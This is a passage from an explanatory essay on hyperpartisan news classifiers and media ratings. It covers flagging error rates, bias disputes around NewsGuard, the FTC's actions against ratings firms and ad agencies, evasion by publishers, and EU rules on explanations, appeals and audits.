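Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2021) that the "very high false positive rate" in the United States had surprised her. She was referring to the 55% of Facebook's flags there that were wrong. The false positive rate as defined here, the share of non-political advertisements that were flagged, was far lower. If the American error rate held worldwide, Facebook wrongly flagged about 40,000 of some 29.6 million non-political advertisements, or roughly one in 700. These mistakes still made up more than half of its flags because undeclared political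 advertisements are rare.

### Unequal flags and unequal behaviour

Critics in the United States say that outlet ratings penalise conservative outlets. Writing for the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, Vazquez (2023) reported in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, extended the complaint to news apps in October. Sibarium (2026), in the *Washington Free Beacon* article *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, objected that NewsGuard licenses its ratings to AI companies while rating Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. NewsGuard answers that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political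 spectrum have criticised or sued it.

A 25-point gap has at least two possible explanations. NewsGuard's journalists may apply the criteria more strictly to conservative outlets, or the conservative outlets in the comparison may meet fewer of those criteria. The average also depends on which outlets the critics chose to compare.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue for the second kind of explanation in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended later, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Even a neutral rule against sharing misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions on the right. The researchers found similar differences in sharing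 in other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

The argument shows that unequal sanctions aren't proof of bias, but Twitter could still have been biased, because a company could apply a rule unfairly to a group that also breaks it more often.

An invented example shows what evidence would separate the two explanations. A classifier screens 1,000 articles from each side and flags 135 on the left and 205 on the right. Both of these situations would produce exactly those numbers:

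| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Different behaviour, same rule** | | |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 50 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 95 | 85 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| **Same behaviour, unequal rule** | | |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 55 | 125 |
| False positive rate | 6% | 14% |

Counting flags isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. People have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged articles from each side, without knowing the outlet or the classifier's verdict. In the first case, they would find that the right published three times as many hyperpartisan articles and that ordinary articles from both sides were equally likely to be flagged. In the second, ordinary right-leaning articles would be more than twice as likely to be flagged as ordinary left-leaning ones.

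### If the labels are slanted

This test is only as reliable as the readers' judgements. If most of the readers lean left, they may label fair conservative articles hyperpartisan, and a rule that treats the two sides unequally would then seem to reflect a real difference in their behaviour. The same objection applies to misinformation research, much of which relies on ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

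One answer is to change who rates the outlets. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of news sites equal weight, as Pennycook and Rand had done. Mosleh and colleagues used both politically balanced ratings and ratings from Republicans alone, and found that conservative users had shared more links to low-quality sites by either standard.

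That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but a Republican panel doesn't remove the effect of familiarity on ratings of whole sites. Pennycook and Rand found that people distrust sites they have never heard of. If conservative users share more links to obscure sites, even Republican raters will give those sites low scores, whatever their quality.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided site ratings by using Community Notes. In this system, users of X (formerly Twitter) write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether the notes are helpful. X's algorithm rates a note helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other both vote for it. The researchers analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024:

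| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes. If this were because more Democrats than Republicans wrote notes about their opponents, the requirement for agreement should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. Republicans also didn't post more, since a random sample contained more posts from Democrats.

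The study counts notes, so it doesn't measure the share of each side's posts that are misleading. Posts that more people see attract more notes, and the researchers could adjust for how many followers an author had but not for how widely X had spread each post. Differences in spread could have inflated the figures in the first row of the table, but they would not easily explain why notes on Republicans' posts were also more likely to reach agreement.

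None of this evidence transfers directly to hyperpartisan news, because an article can be accurate and still extremely one-sided. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for hyperpartisan news. A platform could run one by asking equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers to judge the same articles with the outlets' names removed. If right-leaning readers also found more hyperpartisan articles on the right, it would be hard to attribute extra flags there to biased labels. If only left-leaning readers did, biased labels would be the most likely cause. There is already some reason to worry about wrong flags on the right, since language models have wrongly rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than other reliable outlets.

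A politically balanced panel of readers can't fix a slanted definition. If the readers all follow an instruction to count hostility to the establishment as a sign of hyperpartisanship, they will agree with each other and rate whichever side is out of power as more hyperpartisan.

### The American conflict over ratings

The US government has sided with the critics. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and later its chairman, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the agency sent the company a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena, in May 2025. The demand covered records since 2018, including journalistic materials and the names of the outlets NewsGuard had rated. NewsGuard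 handed over more than 41,000 pages before suing the FTC in February 2026.

The FTC has pursued advertising agencies at the same time, arguing that the largest ones broke antitrust law by agreeing on common "brand safety" standards. MediaPost (2026) quotes the FTC's claim that sites with so-called misinformation fell below a shared floor and "risked becoming categorically ineligible for advertising revenue". Whatever the FTC's motives, the danger is real. If every agency uses the same list, an outlet can lose nearly all its advertising because of one wrong rating, and it can't turn to an agency with a different opinion.

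Omnicom and Interpublic accepted restrictions in 2025 as a condition of their merger, and Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled in April 2026. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for WPP, which admitted no wrongdoing. For ten years, WPP may not direct American advertising using lists or ratings based on political viewpoints, on "misinformation", "bias" or similar terms, or on journalistic standards set by a third party. It may use such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for one, but it may not offer that advertiser's list to another client. The FTC later announced that a court had approved a similar order for Havas, the last of the six big agencies.

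These orders would almost certainly cover a hyperpartisan news classifier, because "bias" and "similar terms" are broad enough to include even a program that measures how an article treats its opponents and ignores which side the article takes. The big agencies in the United States therefore can't use hyperpartisan flags by default, though individual advertisers can still ask for them.

NewsGuard's lawsuit has not gone well so far. At an early hearing, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*, its lawyer said the company had spent over 30% of its revenue on complying with the FTC's demand, lost advertising clients, and stopped publishing some reports on misinformation in the United States. NewsGuard also said it had less than 0.1% of the market for brand safety tools. The FTC's lawyer replied that the demand was part of a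 wider antitrust investigation with 16 other recipients.

The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard on April 16, 2026, saying the agency settlements had made it unnecessary. NewsGuard argued that the settlements made things worse because they kept more agencies from using its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. That ruling doesn't decide whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard for its ratings. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm in October. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

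Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, did better with a similar claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* records that a different judge blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025, finding that the agency had probably made it in retaliation. The FTC appealed, but the ACLU of D.C., which supported Media Matters in court, reports in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the agency withdrew the demand a week after the appeal hearing in April 2026, and that the court dismissed the appeal on May 4.

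### Classifiers in the hands of a government

In these cases the government attacked organisations that rate or monitor the media. A government could also use ratings against outlets that criticise it. No documented case seems to involve a hyperpartisan news classifier, but one would suit the purpose because it can screen every article in a country overnight and its score looks more neutral than an official's opinion.

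Officials could punish outlets with high scores without banning them, by refusing them press passes, auditing them more often or withholding state advertising. Article 25 of the EU's European Media Freedom Act requires public authorities to distribute their advertising by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. A government could present a hyperpartisanship score as such a criterion while controlling the training labels, the threshold and the choice of outlets to screen.

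Investigative outlets would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. An article about a minister's corruption is mostly negative about one side, and it looks even more one-sided if the minister refuses to comment. A government can in effect raise its critics' hyperpartisanship scores by not answering their questions. The communication scholars' definition makes this worse because of its anti-system requirement.

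A government might prefer to pressure a platform into flagging outlets rather than flag them itself. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech they dislike. But proving coercion takes years, and a flagged outlet may never learn that an official had asked for a lower threshold for flagging. A sensible precaution is for platforms to publish every government request about their news classifiers, and for governments to take no part in labelling.

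### Outlets that learn to sound neutral

Toning down the hyperpartisan bus-fare story to evade a classifier takes only a little work:

> The city council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to raise the bus fare from $2.00 to $2.50. Riders said the increase would be hard on low-paid workers.

The rewritten article no longer contains the insults, but it still leaves out the night routes. A language model can rewrite articles this way in seconds. A publisher that can see which articles get flagged can also produce several versions of each and keep whichever one passes.

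After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political advertisements in the United States, and some advertisers evaded the ban by not declaring their advertisements as political. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political advertisements and then ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Five of the most frequent offenders had declared nearly all their advertisements until the election, then stopped declaring them. Facebook caught 3% of the advertisements those five ran afterwards, while advertisers that obeyed the ban lost their audience.

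When publishers tone down stories to evade a classifier, readers see fewer insults, but they also lose a sign that a story is one-sided. Evasion can also make a larger share of flags wrong. If the winning classifier's recall fell from 75.5% to 40% at a base rate of 5%, while its false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 26% to 16%. More of the flagged articles would then come from publishers that weren't trying to evade detection, such as a local paper with a fiery columnist.

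A platform can measure this weakness before a publisher exploits it. It can have a language model tone down 100 hyperpartisan articles without restoring the missing facts, check that human readers still consider them extremely one-sided, and count how many the classifier flags. A more ambitious defence is to compare each article with other outlets' coverage of the same event and look for important facts that only that article omits. That would catch the missing night routes if other outlets had reported them. It wouldn't work for exclusive stories, and it could penalise an outlet for being right when the others had all made the same mistake.

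### Reasons, notice and appeal

To contest a flag effectively, a publisher must know about it and the reason for it. "Hyperpartisan language" is too vague a reason. A useful explanation quotes the passages that count as attacks and names the view that the article leaves out, as annotators should do when they label articles. The publisher can then reply that the insult is a quotation or that the supposedly missing view appears in the ninth paragraph. A generated explanation may not describe what produced the score, so a person should check that the stated reason is enough to justify the flag.

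Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give reasons when it restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Restrictions include removal, lower ranking and the loss of payments. The service must tell the user what it has done, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether automated tools detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision.

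Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept free complaints about such decisions for at least six months after they are made. Platforms must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and they may not leave complaints entirely to automated tools. The user can also go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

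A successful complaint may come too late for a news article that is stale in two days. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, addresses this delay on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A media organisation can declare to the platform that it is editorially independent and answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, among other conditions. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must send the organisation its reasons before it suspends or demotes content for breaking its terms, and allow 24 hours for a reply. It must also give priority to the organisation's complaints.

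The table applies these rules to the possible consequences of a hyperpartisan flag:

| Consequence | Reasons (Article 17) | Complaint (Article 20) | 24 hours to reply (Article 18, Media Freedom Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for breaking the platform's terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower ranking for breaking the platform's terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of payments from the platform | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
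| Tag only | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| An advertiser avoids the outlet | No | No | No |

Whether these rules cover tags is arguable. Their articles don't mention tags, but the European Commission's public database of moderation decisions has a category for labelled content. The rules don't cover advertisers or rating companies, so an outlet that loses its advertising because of a private list has no right to an explanation under them.

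These protections have other gaps. Platforms owe the explanation to the user who posted the content, so if a reader shares a newspaper's article and the platform demotes the post, the newspaper may not be told. A platform might also argue that it has only ranked other articles higher and that nobody has broken its terms. The 24-hour rule has an exception for measures against systemic risks, which include harm to public debate and elections. A platform could plausibly classify the demotion of hyperpartisan news as such a measure and act without waiting for a reply. A small local site may also not know that it has to make a declaration.

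Whatever the law requires, the person who decides an appeal should read the article without seeing the classifier's score or the first reviewer's opinion. If the publisher wins, the platform should restore the article's ranking while the story is still news, display a correction as prominently as the original tag, and remove the flag from the outlet's record.

### Published error rates and outside audits

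Successful appeals reveal only a small part of a classifier's mistakes. Le Pochat and colleagues found that Facebook reversed 1,413 takedowns, about 1.2% of all the advertisements it detected. Their reading of the sample suggests that about 67,000 takedowns were wrong, so roughly 98% of the mistakes went uncorrected. A company that used reversals to measure its error rate would have reported 1.2% instead of 55%.

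Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A single accuracy figure would satisfy few critics, so platforms should publish precision, recall and the false positive rate, measured on random samples and reported separately for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They should also tell each outlet its own figures. These figures would not help a publisher evade the classifier, but a list of the words that raise an article's score would.

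Outsiders need better access to check such figures. Le Pochat and colleagues had to collect advertisements from Facebook's public library page by page. They missed about a quarter of the political ones and couldn't see any that Facebook had rejected before they ran. Very large platforms in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year under Article 37, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. Auditors of a hyperpartisan news classifier would need a random sample of articles it passed as well as those it flagged, and readers from across the political spectrum to judge both.
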